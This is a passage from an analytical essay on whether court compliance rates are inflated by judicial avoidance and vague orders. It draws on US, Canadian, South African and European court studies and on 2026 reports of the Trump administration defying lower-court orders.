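Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, gave the best-known defence of such refusals. He had clerked for Frankfurter while the Court was considering *Brown*, which he thought correct. SCOTUSblog recounts that he wanted to defend that decision while taking its critics seriously. In *Foreword*, Bickel (1961) used the phrase "passive virtues" for the techniques courts use to avoid deciding a contested constitutional question. He developed the argument in a book the following year.

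Bickel argued that a court has three choices when someone challenges a law. It can strike the law down as contrary to principle, uphold it as consistent with principle, or do neither. Doing neither differs from upholding the law, which lends it the Constitution's authority and makes it more legitimate in the public's eyes. Bickel thought this third choice allowed the court to be both principled and practical.

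Bickel believed that political life requires many compromises that no principle could justify. If judges had to rule on all of them, they would have to block measures the country needed or approve measures that were merely expedient. According to *Strictly Liberal Construction* in the Claremont Review of Books, the Court can avoid both forbidding and endorsing such measures by declining to rule on them. Restraint also respects majority rule, which Bickel counted among the principles of a good society. He thought the Court could meanwhile explain and praise the principle at stake, and leave elected politicians to work out how far to follow it.

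Bickel wanted judges to avoid some rulings partly to protect the Court's survival and its capacity to work, and partly to protect the principles it would announce when it did rule. On political questions, he thought judges worried less that people would ignore their judgment than that people perhaps ought to ignore it and wouldn't. A court with this worry would hold back some orders that the government was certain to obey, which would lower its compliance rate. Avoidance inflates the rate only when judges leave out the cases in which obedience is least likely.

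Many scholars were appalled by Bickel's position. A critic in The New York Review of Books wrote that he had tried to have his constitutional law "both ways", using principle to urge the Court to act and prudence to restrain it. The most influential reply, the legal scholar Gerald Gunther's *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"* (1964), summed up Bickel's position as "the 100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". Gunther accepted that the Court could turn down petitions where Congress had given it that choice, but denied that it had a general freedom to decline cases within its jurisdiction.

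*Naim* was a good example for Gunther. If *Brown* made race a forbidden basis for law, he argued, bans on interracial marriage were invalid however the South reacted. Herbert Wechsler, another leading critic of the period, found the dismissal of *Naim* "wholly without basis in the law". The disagreement also affects which cases one counts as eligible. On Gunther's view, the Court had a duty to decide *Naim*, so its silence was a failure of oversight. Someone who accepts Bickel's view could agree that the Court had grounds to act and still think it served the Constitution better by waiting.

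Bickel's defence of avoidance depends partly on whether it protects a court, and Delaney finds little evidence either way. She assumes for the sake of argument that it does, and asks what a court might lose by avoiding cases. If people come to expect a court to avoid divisive issues, they may be less willing to accept a ruling on one, so the court could build legitimacy for decades and remain afraid to use it.

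Leah Litman, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the US Supreme Court's passivity now serves a different end. In an interview with Michigan Law, she defines "passive vices" as occasions when passivity does serious harm that Bickel overlooked or underestimated. Her examples come from the second Trump administration. Lower courts had ruled against its attempts to cancel foreign aid and medical research grants that Congress had funded, and the Supreme Court paused those rulings without definitively deciding the merits. The Court also intervened in the administration's favour on immigration stops in Los Angeles and on sending people to countries they did not come from.

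When the Supreme Court pauses a lower court's order, the government no longer has to obey it, so the order can drop out of the compliance record before anyone knows whether the government would have complied. If the justices tend to pause the orders that the government resists most, lower courts will appear to get more obedience than they could have got on their own.

Litman finds it plausible that the Court's passivity is designed to enable the administration and weaken the checks on it, and she does not attribute it to fear of defiance. She is describing what the Court's conduct is suited to achieve, not the justices' private aims. The justices may have thought the lower courts were wrong. The effect on the record is the same whichever explanation is right.

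### Ruling against the government and giving it time

Some courts have few ways to refuse a case. Judges in apartheid South Africa used narrow rules of standing to keep out people who challenged the government, so the post-apartheid constitution made access to the courts unusually easy. Canada loosened its standing rules in the 1970s, and Canadian governments can send constitutional questions straight to the Supreme Court, which has dealt with about 90 of them. Delaney argues that courts in both countries therefore do more of their avoiding at the end of a case, when they choose the remedy.

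Their main tool is the suspended declaration of invalidity. The court finds that a law violates the constitution but leaves it in force for a set period to give the legislature time to replace it. Canada's Supreme Court first did this in 1985, after finding that Manitoba should have been passing its laws in French as well as English since 1890. Striking down the English-only laws immediately would have left the province with almost no valid statutes, so the court gave it time to translate them. The judges were trying to prevent legal chaos, which explains the suspension without assuming that they feared defiance.

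The technique then spread to cases without such an emergency. By about 2015, the Canadian court had suspended its remedy in 20 judgments under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and the South African Constitutional Court had suspended invalidity in at least 34 cases. Canada has since become stricter. In *Ontario v. G* (2020), its Supreme Court held that a government asking for a suspension must show why the public interest requires one.

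Two South African cases suggest that politics can influence the choice. In 1995 the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty, although most South Africans supported it. Drawing on the legal scholar Theunis Roux, Delaney writes that the court could do this safely because the leaders of the governing African National Congress agreed with the ruling. Ten years later the court found that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was unconstitutional. The public was again hostile, but this time the party's leaders were divided, and the court gave Parliament a year to change the law.

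The second order was stronger than it looks, however, because the court's own wording would automatically become part of the Marriage Act if Parliament missed the deadline. Parliament could choose how to extend marriage but could not prevent it by doing nothing, and it passed a new law just before the year was up. A delay with this kind of default makes people wait, but the change does not depend on the government's goodwill when the delay ends.

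The weaker form is more troubling because it can leave an unconstitutional law in force. In *Bedford* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada found that the law against brothels endangered sex workers and violated their right to security of the person, but it let the law stand for a year. During that year, police could lawfully enforce it, and the women who had won the case could still be prosecuted under it. Parliament met the deadline in 2014 by passing a replacement that made buying sex a crime. A record of whether legislatures meet such deadlines would count this as full compliance, but it would not show whether sex workers had become safer.

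Canada's constitution also has a notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature keep a law in force for five years at a time despite a conflict with certain Charter rights. A legislature that uses it rejects the court's conclusion without breaking the law, so a researcher has to decide whether to count this as defiance or as a separate category. A suspended declaration lets politicians write the solution, which gives them less reason to override the court. Delaney suggests that these declarations may partly explain why legislatures had so seldom used the clause by 2016.

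### Orders too vague to break

The best-known open-ended order is the second *Brown* decision. In 1954 the US Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional but ordered no remedy. In *Brown II*, a year later, it told local judges to see that school districts admitted Black children without discrimination "with all deliberate speed". The Court required a prompt start but set no deadline for finishing. In the 1963–64 school year, according to Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991), only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

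A school board that had done almost nothing by 1958 had plainly frustrated the ruling, but it was harder to show that the board had disobeyed it. Staton and Vanberg built a theory on this difference in *The Value of Vagueness* (2008). They assume that voters and other third parties can punish a government for disobedience only if they notice it. A clear order makes disobedience easier to notice, which puts more pressure on the government to obey but also makes the court's weakness more obvious if the government refuses. A court that expects cooperation should therefore write clearly, while one that expects refusal may prefer wording so loose that nobody can prove a breach.

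Suppose a court issues 20 orders. The government does everything the judges hoped for in eight cases, openly refuses in two, and makes a half-hearted effort in ten. If the orders were clear, the half-hearted efforts are breaches and the compliance rate is 40 percent. If the orders were vague, the same behavior could produce a rate of 80 percent if a researcher leaves out the ten doubtful cases, or 90 percent if the researcher accepts the government's word that it complied in them.

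In the formal version of the theory, as *Rational Remedies* restates it, a court should generally write more clearly as the government's aims move further from its own, because a reluctant government needs more pressure. This contradicts the simple advice to be vague with hostile governments, which holds only if the court places an extremely high value on keeping defiance out of public view. A vague order to a hostile government therefore suggests that the court is very afraid of exposing defiance, or that it has some other reason to be vague.

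The other reason may be that judges are unsure how to achieve a result. *Rational Remedies* tests this on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which publishes reports on whether states have carried out each of its orders. The data cover 292 remedies in 45 cases that the court decided between 2005 and 2009. Two coders separately rated how clear each remedy was, and they agreed fairly well.

In one of the cases, about the killing of 37 prisoners in Venezuela, the court's orders varied in clarity. It ordered the state to pay $75,000 for each victim, which was unambiguous. It also ordered a public apology within six months, which was fairly clear, and a human rights training programme for police and prison officers, which was vague. Transferring money takes no special knowledge, but designing a training programme that changes how guards behave takes knowledge that judges may not have. The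 study found that the court wrote less clearly when a task needed such expertise.

States carried out about 40 percent of the Inter-American Court's clear or fairly clear orders and only 14 percent of its vague ones. Wording cannot explain the whole gap, since paying compensation is also easier than reforming a police force. Still, the low rate for vague orders suggests that vagueness did not hide disobedience, probably because the Court keeps checking and decides for itself whether a state has done enough. Vague wording improves a court's record mainly when nobody checks compliance or when the government judges its own.

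Both explanations fit *Brown II*. Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion mentioned school buildings, transport, staffing and redrawn districts, which the justices could not have settled for every town in the South. They also had good reason to expect resistance, though Warren wrote that disagreement with the ruling was no excuse for delay. The reforms that judges least know how to design are often the ones that governments most dislike, so one can seldom tell from the wording of a single order why the judges left it loose. The same ambiguity applies to the Supreme Court's 2025 instruction that the government "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported.

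### Disobedience that goes unpunished

A court can hold back again after the government has disobeyed, by not punishing it. Parrillo's study of US federal agencies, *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), found that some trial judges were willing to hold agencies in contempt and a few were willing to punish them. Higher courts almost never let the punishment stand, and sometimes stepped in at the last moment to save an agency from a large fine or an official from jail.

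Judges have reasons for this restraint besides fear of defiance. An agency may have missed a deadline because it lacked money or staff, and a fine would leave it with less of both. But when a judge responds to a missed deadline by setting a new one, the order is still pending and nobody has to record a breach. A researcher who counts only contempt findings or penalties will therefore find little defiance, even by an agency that often disobeys. The number and length of the extensions a court grants may be a better measure.

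Courts that decline to punish officials can still shame them, but they have an interest in keeping the threat of a penalty vague. An agency that has never been fined might still be cautious, but if it saw a higher court cancel a fine, it would learn how little it had to fear.

### Epstein and Knight's advice to judges

Epstein and Knight bring most of these techniques together as advice for judges who want governments to respect their decisions. The first of their four methods is to anticipate how the people now in power will react. Judges can interpret the law in a way that those people will tolerate, or write vaguely when they expect opposition.

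Courts can also collect information. The US Supreme Court lets the federal government submit its views in other people's cases without asking permission, and Epstein and Knight suspect the Court allows this partly to learn how the government would respond to a ruling. At the European Union's Court of Justice, the side that more member states support in their written observations is more likely to win. Better information makes a court's orders more effective, but it also makes the court's compliance rate more misleading, as better foresight does in the model.

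Courts also consider who will be in power next. Research on Argentina found that judges who feared impeachment or worse worried less about the current government than about its successor. The officials who have to carry out a ruling against an outgoing government may be the ones who wanted it, so the ruling may be less brave than it looks.

The third method is avoidance, through control of the docket, careful timing and doctrines such as the political question. Epstein and Knight warn that avoidance differs from hearing a case and deferring to the government. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. If it had declined to rule, the government could still have continued the exclusion, but without the Court's approval. Neither course would have given the government an order to defy, so a compliance rate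 cannot distinguish between them.

The last method is to win public support, so that politicians lose more by disobeying. Mexico's Supreme Court ran a publicity campaign. A German constitutional judge, Dieter Grimm, published a letter urging people to comply with a controversial ruling on church and state. India's Supreme Court strengthened its position partly by expanding rights with broad appeal. If these efforts work, the government becomes more willing to obey, whereas avoidance only changes which orders it receives. A court with public support can also take risks that it used to avoid. Some of its bolder orders will be disobeyed, so its compliance rate may fall even as its power grows.

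## Do courts hold back because they fear defiance?

A court that turns away a case or softens an order may not fear the government at all. The law may have required that result, or the judges may have agreed with the government, had too many cases, or preferred to develop the law in small steps. Fear of defiance is the explanation that would inflate the compliance rate. If the law required the court to stay out, the case was never eligible. If judges turn cases away for lack of time, regardless of the government's likely response, the missing orders are about as easy to obey as the issued ones, so the rate is not distorted.

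Workload explains much of what a top court turns away. *Dynamic Agenda-Setting on the United States Supreme Court* (Epstein, Segal and Victor 2002) reports that the Court received 1,055 requests for review in its 1950 term and granted 106, or 10 percent. In the 1999 term it received 7,374 and granted 92, or about 1 percent. The Court took nearly as many cases as before, so the lower rate is not evidence that the justices had become more timid.

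A court that prefers small steps is harder to tell apart from one that fears defiance. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress for exceeding its power over interstate commerce, the first such ruling in 60 years. It then declined several similar cases. The legal scholar Barry Friedman suggested that the justices were waiting to see what Congress would do. They may also have wanted lower courts to work through the new rule first. In 2000 the Court struck down part of another federal statute on the same ground, which fits both explanations.

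Some courts also look for disobedience. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* notes that the justices can choose cases to correct lower courts that have not complied with earlier rulings. This motive would add disputes about defiance to the docket, the opposite of what fear would do.

### What the justices said in private

Judges seldom admit in public that outside pressure affects them. While the Supreme Court was considering President Obama's health care law in 2012, Justice Clarence Thomas dismissed the political pressure on the Court as "just noise". Hall (2015), in *The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion*, cites this remark and notes that three months later Chief Justice John Roberts unexpectedly joined the liberal justices in upholding the law. The vote does not show whether Roberts gave way to pressure.

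Private records reveal more. When *Naim v. Naim*, the interracial marriage case, reached the Court in 1955, a law clerk advised Justice Harold Burton to vote to hear it, but hesitated because "we ought to give the present fire a chance to burn down". Burton voted to dismiss. Four other justices wanted to decide the case, which was enough to take it, but the Court put it on hold. At the next vote only three still wanted to hear it, and all nine eventually agreed to send it back to Virginia. Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the order, later said the likely negative reaction to a decision had been an important consideration.

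The justices discussed resistance openly while drafting the second *Brown* decision on school segregation. Cheruvu (2021), in *Courts, Constraints, and Public Opinion in Europe*, draws on a memorandum in which Justice Felix Frankfurter looked for criteria that would not invite evasion but would leave enough "give" for local problems. He also worried that a fixed deadline would look arbitrary and alienate Southerners whom the Court might otherwise win over.

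These records show that fear of a hostile response has affected some of the Court's decisions. But they come from one of the most dangerous confrontations in its history, and historians study such cases because they were dramatic. Between 1954 and 1957 the Court also received at least five other petitions on major segregation issues. It granted only one, and disposed of that case without a full hearing. To find out whether judges generally behave this way, researchers have to compare many cases, and in most of them the judges left no memorandum about their motives.

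### Defiance, override and retaliation

Politicians who dislike a ruling can disobey it, or they can override it by changing the law so that the ruling no longer applies. They can also retaliate against the court by cutting its budget, removing part of its jurisdiction, adding judges or impeaching sitting ones. Many studies that find judges responding to politicians test for the threat of override or retaliation, not for fear of defiance.

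| Threat | What politicians do | Rulings it should discourage most |
|---|---|---|
| Defiance | Leave the order in force and refuse to carry it out | Unwelcome rulings that politicians or their officials must carry out |
| Override | Change the law behind the ruling | Rulings on the meaning of ordinary statutes, which a new statute can reverse |
| Retaliation | Punish the court or its judges | Any unwelcome ruling while politicians are hostile to the court |

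The threats also affect a compliance rate differently. A government may obey a ruling fully until the legislature overrides it, or obey it and then punish the judges. If judges hold back because they fear override or retaliation, they withhold some orders the government would have obeyed. Withholding those orders does not necessarily raise the compliance rate and could lower it.

Epstein and colleagues tested whether fear of being overridden by Congress affects which cases the Supreme Court hears. They reasoned that a Court at odds with Congress would hear fewer statutory cases and more constitutional ones, because Congress can reverse the Court's reading of a statute much more easily than its reading of the Constitution. They expected a weaker effect when the justices are united, since earlier research suggested that Congress is unlikely to override near-unanimous decisions.

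They compared the Court's mix of cases across its 1946 to 1992 terms. For each term, they placed the median justice and the key members of Congress on a liberal-conservative scale. They used these positions and the president's party to work out whether Congress could reverse a statutory ruling that the median justice favoured. Distance from Congress had a clear effect only when the justices were also divided among themselves. In the 1947 term, for example, the predicted share of statutory decisions was 11 to 12 percentage points lower than it would have been without pressure from Congress.

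The main weakness is that the Court faced a real threat of override in only three or four terms, depending on how the model represents Congress. The estimated fall for the 1967 term ranges from 3 to 11 points. Even if the result is right, it does not support the idea that courts avoid defiance, because a court can escape override by issuing rulings that politicians have more reason to defy. The justices were choosing constitutional cases, in which they may strike down a law altogether, and Epstein and colleagues note that this may put legislation at greater risk.

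*Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review* (Segal, Westerland and Lindquist 2011) studied cases in which the Court reviewed federal statutes. It used the original votes on each law to estimate how much the current Congress and the justices would support that law. According to *Judicial Majoritarianism* (Hall and Ura 2015), Congress's views appeared to influence the Court when the two were ideologically far apart, but the results cast serious doubt on the idea that the justices were anticipating an override by ordinary statute. Retaliation and defiance remain possible reasons. The study was also limited to challenges the Court had agreed to hear.

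Other evidence points more directly to retaliation. The political scientist Tom S. Clark found in 2009 that the U.S. Supreme Court strikes down fewer laws when Congress is considering more bills to curb it. Research on Argentina's Supreme Court is harder to interpret. Epstein and Knight report that the court tended to rule for the government when the regime was unified, and often against it when the regime was divided. A united government can more easily pass a new law, remove judges or ignore their rulings, so the pattern is consistent with all three threats.

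### Starting from laws instead of cases

A study of decided cases can miss the Supreme Court's restraint, because the justices may have turned away the challenges that worried them most. In *Ducking trouble*, Harvey and Friedman (2009) therefore started with statutes. According to Hall and Ura, Harvey and Friedman followed all of the more than 3,700 federal laws enacted between 1987 and 2001 and recorded whether and when the Court reviewed each one. The Court was less likely to hear a challenge, especially to a landmark law, when Congress was in an ideological position to constrain it.

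In an earlier article, *Pulling Punches* (2006), Harvey and Friedman looked at which laws the Court struck down. The estimated chance that it would invalidate a given law rose nearly fourfold, from 0.036 percent to 0.137 percent, when Congress did not constrain it. But the Court reviewed only 42 of the laws and struck down 22, so the estimates depend on a small number of decisions. They also depend heavily on one political change, the Republican takeover of Congress in the 1994 election. The conservative Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist struck down more federal laws after that, but other changes in those years may have contributed.

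Hall and Ura kept the method but used fewer laws and a longer period. They studied 260 laws enacted from 1949 to 2008 that leading newspapers had treated as important at the end of a congressional session. The Court heard 122 challenges to these laws and struck down all or part of a law 51 times. For each year, Hall and Ura estimated how likely each law was to have the support of the pivotal politician, whose backing it would need to pass again.

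A year after enactment, a law with low support in Congress had a 3.5 percent chance of being struck down, compared with 1.7 percent for a law with high support. Nearly all of the difference arose when the Court chose its cases. The chance that it would hear a challenge fell from 9 percent for the least supported laws to 3 percent for the most supported. Once the justices had agreed to hear a challenge, Congress's support for the law made no detectable difference to the outcome. A researcher who studied only the decided cases would have wrongly concluded that the justices paid no attention to Congress.

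Hall and Ura also tested whether the justices simply agreed with the politicians. They found that Congress's support mattered when the Court and Congress were ideologically far apart, which suggests that the justices were worried about an unfriendly Congress. If simple agreement were the explanation, that support would have mattered most when the justices and the politicians held similar views of the law in question. The finding is some of the best evidence against Dahl's account, in which the Court rarely obstructs politicians because it shares their views.

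The statistical support for this last step is weaker. The difference between a distant Congress and a friendly one was significant in a one-tailed test (p = .03), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .06, just above the usual .05 cutoff.

Hall and Ura accept that the justices may have feared either sanctions or defiance. In many of these cases, the justices seem more likely to have feared sanctions, because striking down a federal law often leaves officials little to carry out. If the law creates a crime, for example, lower courts can stop convicting people under it whatever Congress thinks.

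By contrast, Ryan Owens found no evidence in *The Separation of Powers and Supreme Court Agenda Setting* (2010) that Congress or the president influenced justices' votes on whether to take a case. He examined individual justices' votes on 542 petitions about federal statutes from the 1953 to 1993 terms, all of which had reached the list of cases that the justices discuss in conference. He accounted for other reasons to take a case, such as disagreement among lower courts.

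The studies may conflict because their designs differ. People who expect the Court to turn them away may never petition it, and lower-court judges may have avoided rulings that would provoke a confrontation. Law clerks and justices then decide which petitions to discuss. If the sensitive cases drop out before the justices vote, their votes on the remaining petitions will show no effect of politics. Owens also included cases in which the Court only had to interpret a statute, whereas Harvey and Friedman studied constitutional challenges, so the two studies did not test exactly the same threat.

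Both results could also be right, with litigants doing most of the holding back. Hall and Ura assume that justices who want to strike down a law can always find a suitable case, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the choices of litigants and lower courts. The compliance record would omit the same cases whoever kept them out. But the Court itself would then be less cautious than it appears from the record, and reforming its rules for choosing cases would change little.

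### Who has to carry out the ruling

The best way to separate fear of defiance from the other threats is to compare rulings politicians could ignore with rulings they could not. Hall (2014) did this in *The Semiconstrained Court* by dividing the Supreme Court's cases into two groups. "Vertical" cases concern criminal law, civil liability or the running of the courts, and lower-court judges carry out the rulings. "Lateral" cases are all the others, and their rulings depend on people outside the judiciary, usually elected officials or their agents.

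Lower courts rarely defy the Supreme Court, even when its ruling is unpopular. Elected officials have to think about voters, so they are more likely to carry out popular rulings than unpopular ones. If the justices fear defiance, public opinion and Congress should influence them more in lateral cases, such as school cases, where elected officials carry out the ruling, than in criminal cases, where lower courts do. Fear of retaliation would not obviously produce this difference, since Congress can cut the Court's budget over a criminal ruling as easily as over a school ruling.

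Hall ran two analyses of the justices' final votes, one on whether decisions were liberal or conservative and one on whether the Court struck down federal statutes. In both, outside pressure influenced the justices more where defiance was a realistic concern. It constrained them heavily in important lateral cases, but much less in vertical ones. They could usually ignore it in unimportant cases, because few people would care enough to resist a ruling. Hall concludes that constraint is a significant factor in only a small part of the Court's docket.

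Hall's study is the most direct test of the motive, but the two groups of cases differ in more than who carries out the ruling. Criminal appeals and school disputes raise different legal questions, attract different interest groups and may provoke different amounts of retaliation. The study also covers only cases the Court chose to hear, and a later article by Hall and Ura lists it among those with selection bias. If the justices had already turned away the lateral cases they feared most, Hall's results probably understate the effect of fear.

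The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on what happens after the justices take a case. Hall found outside influence on their final votes, including votes to strike down federal laws, while Hall and Ura found none at that stage. But Hall used the general public mood and the ideology of Congress to measure outside pressure, while Hall and Ura used estimated support for the particular law. Hall and Ura also did not separate vertical from lateral cases, which could hide an effect confined to one group.

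*The Threat of Non-Implementation and the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Ballingrud 2018) focuses on lateral cases and finds that the Court was more likely to rule for the federal government as the president's ideology moved further from the median justice's. Agreement cannot easily explain this result, because justices who followed only their own views should have ruled for a distant president less often. But the result might instead arise because an administration that expects an unsympathetic Court brings only its strongest cases, and then wins more of them.

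The litigation over President Trump's travel bans shows how hard it is to identify a court's motive in a single lateral case. Federal judges blocked the first ban within days in January 2017, but border officials reportedly kept detaining travellers at airports. Trump attacked the courts, and his administration replaced the ban twice. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the third version, holding that Congress had given the president broad discretion over who could enter the country. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that officials should respect the Constitution even when courts cannot review what they do. Ballingrud thinks this came close to admitting that the Court was unwilling to challenge the executive on such matters, but Kennedy could equally have been giving his sincere view of the limits of judicial power.

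Studies also disagree about when public opinion constrains the Court most. Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth (2011), in *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court*, found that the public's mood mattered most in cases that attracted little attention, whereas Hall found the strongest constraint in important lateral cases. Casillas and colleagues divided cases by prominence, while Hall also considered who would carry out the ruling, so part of the disagreement may come from how they grouped the cases. *Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court? Possibly Yes (But We're Not Sure Why)* compared individual cases instead of whole terms and concluded that public opinion probably does have an effect, but could not explain why. The justices may fear an angry public, or the same events may change the views of both the public and the justices.

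### Clearer opinions for reluctant readers

Fear of defiance might also affect how clearly judges write. *U.S. Supreme Court Opinions and Their Audiences* (Black et al., 2016) compared the clarity of the Court's opinions with the likelihood that federal agencies, states and others would not comply. The justices generally wrote more clearly when they had reason to expect noncompliance. This fits the formal version of Staton and Vanberg's theory, in which courts usually write more clearly for reluctant governments.

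Ballingrud found mixed evidence in lateral cases, with somewhat more support for clarity than for deliberate vagueness. If that is right, the Supreme Court often responds to the risk of defiance by making its orders harder to evade. The selection effect would then be smaller than if the Court always retreated, because some risky orders would remain in the record, worded so that a breach is easy to identify.

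Both studies depend on how well software can measure the clarity of a legal opinion. Ballingrud used the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, as did Black and colleagues, according to Epstein and Knight. It was designed for ordinary speech and writing, and Epstein and Knight doubt that anyone has tested it enough on legal texts. An opinion can use simple words and still leave a government unsure what the ruling requires.

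### Governments before the European Court of Justice

Member states can tell the European Court of Justice how they want it to rule by submitting written observations in pending cases, including cases to which they are not parties. In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) used these observations to estimate how governments would react to a ruling. They attributed the success of the side with more observations to political threats, since a large group of governments could agree to override a decision.

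One objection is that governments may support the side with the better legal argument, and that this argument may persuade the judges. Stone Sweet and Brunell made a broader criticism in 2012 after analysing the same data. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, and that non-compliance by states tends to bring more cases to the court rather than paralyse it. Changing the EU treaties requires the agreement of every member state, so a government that likes a treaty ruling can block any attempt to reverse it. Carrubba and colleagues defended their findings in a reply. The two sides disagree about why the observations matter, which a correlation between observations and outcomes cannot settle by itself.

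Cheruvu addresses the legal objection more directly by using the opinions of the court's advocates general. An advocate general is a member of the court who recommends a decision before the judges rule, which gives researchers a separate estimate of what the law requires. American studies have no close equivalent. Cheruvu analysed cases that national courts had referred to the European court between 1997 and 2008, and found that the judges gave governments more flexibility in carrying out a ruling when member states threatened not to comply and the judges agreed with the advocate general.

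This suggests that judges may follow the law on who should win while softening what the loser has to do. Always ruling for hostile governments would damage a court's reputation for consistency, whereas a flexible order upholds the legal principle and lowers the risk of open refusal. The study covers only cases that reached a judgment, so it offers better evidence on softened orders than on avoided cases. An advocate general's opinion is also an imperfect measure of the law, because the advocate may consider politics too. Governments that oppose a ruling may also know about practical difficulties that justify more flexibility.

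Vanberg's work on Germany suggests that judges should fear defiance less, and so rule more boldly, when the public supports the court and would easily notice disobedience. Epstein and Knight cite Vanberg among the researchers who find that judges try to gauge how politicians and voters will react. They also describe two German tax rulings in which the judges left the required steps vague because they worried about compliance. But tax law is complicated, so the judges may have had reason to leave the details to the legislature even if they expected it to obey.

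### How far the evidence supports the premise

There is fairly good evidence from private papers, from studies that follow laws instead of cases, and from more than one court that judges sometimes hold back when politicians are hostile. There is moderate support for the narrower claim that they hold back because they fear defiance, but only in prominent disputes where elected officials or their staff would have to carry out an unpopular ruling. Hall's comparison is the main statistical evidence for this claim, and Ballingrud's results and Cheruvu's European study are consistent with it. None of them can fully separate defiance from the other threats, because a government willing to ignore a court is often willing to punish it too.

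There is little reason to think that fear of defiance much affects the record in criminal appeals, private lawsuits and other rulings that lower courts carry out. The evidence comes mostly from courts that governments usually obey. Courts whose judges risk suspension or impeachment probably hold back more, though not necessarily because they fear defiance.

A single compliance rate can hide this difference between cases. Suppose a court issues 90 orders to lower courts and 10 to the government. If the lower courts obey 87 and the government obeys 5, the overall rate is 92 percent, even though the government ignored half the orders it received. Those ten orders may be the ones the judges thought safest to issue, so even the government's 50 percent could overstate how often it would have obeyed if the judges had not held back.

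## What happens when the hard cases cannot be avoided?

If selection inflates compliance rates, an overseer that cannot choose its cases should meet more defiance than one that can. An overseer should also meet more defiance when it starts to demand more. The second Trump administration offers a test of both predictions, because people have filed more than 700 lawsuits against its policies, and the courts that hear them differ in how freely they can choose cases. The Supreme Court picks most of the cases it decides in full, while federal trial judges have to rule on whatever people file.

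Trial judges still have some room for avoidance. They can dismiss a suit for lack of standing, delay a ruling, or order less than the plaintiff wants. Some government conduct also never reaches them. In *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, Farrier (2026) doubts that any court will rule on the strikes that the US carried out without congressional authorisation in Iran and against alleged drug smugglers at sea. The trial courts' docket therefore leaves out some eligible cases, but probably far fewer hard ones than the Supreme Court's does.

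### Violations in 31 lawsuits

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of the Trump administration's first 15 months. Trial judges in at least 31 lawsuits, over matters such as mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts, ruled that the administration was violating a court order. That is about one in eight of the suits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration's actions.

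Associated Press reporters began with cases that watchdog groups had compiled, added others from news reports, and checked them against court records, according to *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders*. Each of the 31 cases in the total rests on a judge's ruling. The total excludes four other cases in which judges criticised the government's response without clearly finding a violation.

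It also excludes disputes that a judge has yet to decide. An injunction protects grants for mental health staff in schools, and California and 15 other states say the Education Department is evading it by limiting the initial funding to six months. The department says the injunction does not forbid the limit. The judge had not ruled as of May 2026, but some school districts said they had already issued layoff notices or cut jobs.

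Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) uses a wider test and lists 34 cases, excluding the recent wave of immigration detention cases. It includes any case in which a judge voiced concern about non-compliance, so a remark that the government "hardly appeared to comply" counts the same as a formal contempt finding. Its total is close to the first one, although the first consists entirely of findings.

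Judges found no violation in about seven of every eight suits in which they blocked a policy. That 88 percent is a share of lawsuits rather than orders, and it includes any suit in which a breach by the government went unnoticed or unproven, so it is not a compliance rate.

Even so, one in eight is high by past standards. Legal scholars and former judges told the Associated Press that they could recall at most a few violations in any other recent president's full four-year term, or in Trump's first. They were relying on memory, so a search of old court records might turn up more. But trial judges also had to rule on whatever cases came before them under those presidents, so their lack of choice cannot by itself explain the 31 violations.

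The bigger change was probably in the government. A president who avoids policies that courts are likely to block, and who tells officials to obey when they lose, will give trial judges an excellent record whether or not the judges could have made an unwilling president obey. In those years the government did the selecting, much as states that sign only treaties they like will mostly keep them. The trial courts' good record was therefore weak evidence of how they would fare against a government more willing to test them.

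### Detention cases

A person in custody can file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to make the government justify the detention. Immigrants filed 66 of these petitions in January 2025 and 6,621 in January 2026, according to an analysis in The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures*. Judges cannot decline to consider them the way the Supreme Court can decline to hear appeals.

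In *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, Pompilio and Wittes (2026) describe a database they built for the legal affairs site Lawfare. It covers 300 immigration cases in which the government failed to follow a specific court order. The most common violation, found in 143 cases, was failing to file a required document by the deadline, though some of these filings were only an hour or a day late. In 110 cases, the government did not release a detainee on time. In eight cases, it deported people whose removal a judge had forbidden. A single case can involve several violations.

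One petitioner, Alberto Castaneda Mondragon, was in a Minnesota hospital with skull fractures, tied to his bed and guarded by immigration officers. On January 23, 2026, a judge ordered his release and told the government to confirm it by January 26. The government missed the deadline, and two days later the judge threatened to start contempt proceedings unless he had an assurance by two o'clock that afternoon. The government's letters that day apparently satisfied him.

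Nearly all the cases ended in compliance, usually after a follow-up order or a threat of fines, and judges rarely had to hold anyone in contempt. Pompilio and Wittes consider the judges effective at getting the government to comply, but much less effective at punishing those responsible. These results are evidence against the idea that trial judges are powerless once they can't choose their cases. But a detainee who is held for days or weeks after a court orders their release still loses that time.

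The database is not a random sample. Minnesota accounts for 199 of the 300 cases and New Jersey for 57, partly because lists of violations already existed there. A Minnesota judge had compiled one, and a New Jersey judge had ordered the government to report its own failures. Some of the New Jersey violations left no trace in the case files, so the judges might never have learned of them otherwise. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* warns in its introduction that much is unknown about how often the government defies these orders.

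| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, May 2026 | Lawsuits over policy and other moves in which a trial judge found a violation | At least 31 |
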